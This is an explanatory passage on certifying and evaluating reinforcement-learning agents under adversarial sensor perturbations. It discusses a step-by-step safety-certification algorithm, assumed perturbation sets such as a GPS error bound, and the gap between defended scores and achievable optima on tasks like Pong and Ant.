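Surviving many attacks does not prove that a policy is safe. Zhang and colleagues used a mathematical bound on the network to calculate the share of a game agent's actions that provably no permitted error could change. For the smoothed agent that used a search in training, the share was 0% in all four games, including Pong, where it scored a perfect 21 under attack. The bound is cautious, so 0% means only that the method could not guarantee any of the agent's actions.

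A guarantee about actions may also be stronger than a designer needs. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, require only that the system never enters an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. In their deterministic POMDP, each state produces one observation, such as a camera image, and each action has one outcome. The true state is known during training, so one network learns to estimate it from the observation, and a second learns to choose actions from the estimate.

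To test a given error size ε, their algorithm starts from a known state and follows the policy step by step:

1. It bounds how far an error of at most ε can shift the estimated state.
2. It finds every action that some estimate within that bound could trigger.
3. It simulates each of these actions and repeats the process from every state they lead to.

If none of the resulting paths reaches an unsafe state, no error of size ε can cause an accident within the period. The algorithm tries increasing values of ε and returns one that is certainly safe, though a larger one might be safe too. The number of paths can multiply at every step when errors can trigger several actions, so the guarantee is practical only over short periods or for policies that errors seldom affect. The guarantee also relies on a correct simulator. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under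 Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) is a more recent example of related work.

Guarantees of this type hold only for errors inside the assumed set. An agent that tracks possible states is especially vulnerable if that set is too small. Suppose the designer assumes that a car's GPS is wrong by at most one metre, and one reading is wrong by three. The car then removes its true position from its list of possible positions and plans for places where it is not. A later reading may empty the list, which at least reveals that the assumption was false.

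The usual perturbation set for images allows a small change to every pixel, which leaves most objects where they were. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that defences built for such small changes fail when a change alters the meaning of the image.

### What the scores are compared with

None of these studies reports the POMDP optimum for its main tasks. They compare a defended policy with its own score on exact readings, with an undefended policy or with other defences. Zhang and colleagues came closest on the small grid with traps, where the solver SARSOP earned nearly the maximum reward against a fixed adversary. They did not use a POMDP solver on the robot tasks because such solvers can handle only much simpler environments.

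In a few tasks, it is possible to tell what score is achievable under sensor errors without a solver. Some policy reaches the highest score in Pong and CartPole despite the errors, and a simple plan guarantees a score on the 5 × 5 grid. Smoothing left no room for improvement in Pong, but the worst-case rule on the 5 × 5 grid scored hundreds of points below a plan that needs no sensor.

There are no such clues for the robot tasks. On Ant, the best defended policy scored 3,765 under attack, while the best score on exact readings was 5,696, from ordinary PPO with memory. Most of that 1,931-point gap may be unavoidable with unreliable readings, or a better policy might close much of it. For random noise, a planner such as POMCP could help settle this, since it needs only a simulator and any score it reached would be achievable with that sensor. Under attack, the corresponding benchmark is the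 highest score that a policy can guarantee against every permitted error, which is harder to estimate because each new policy needs its own adversary.
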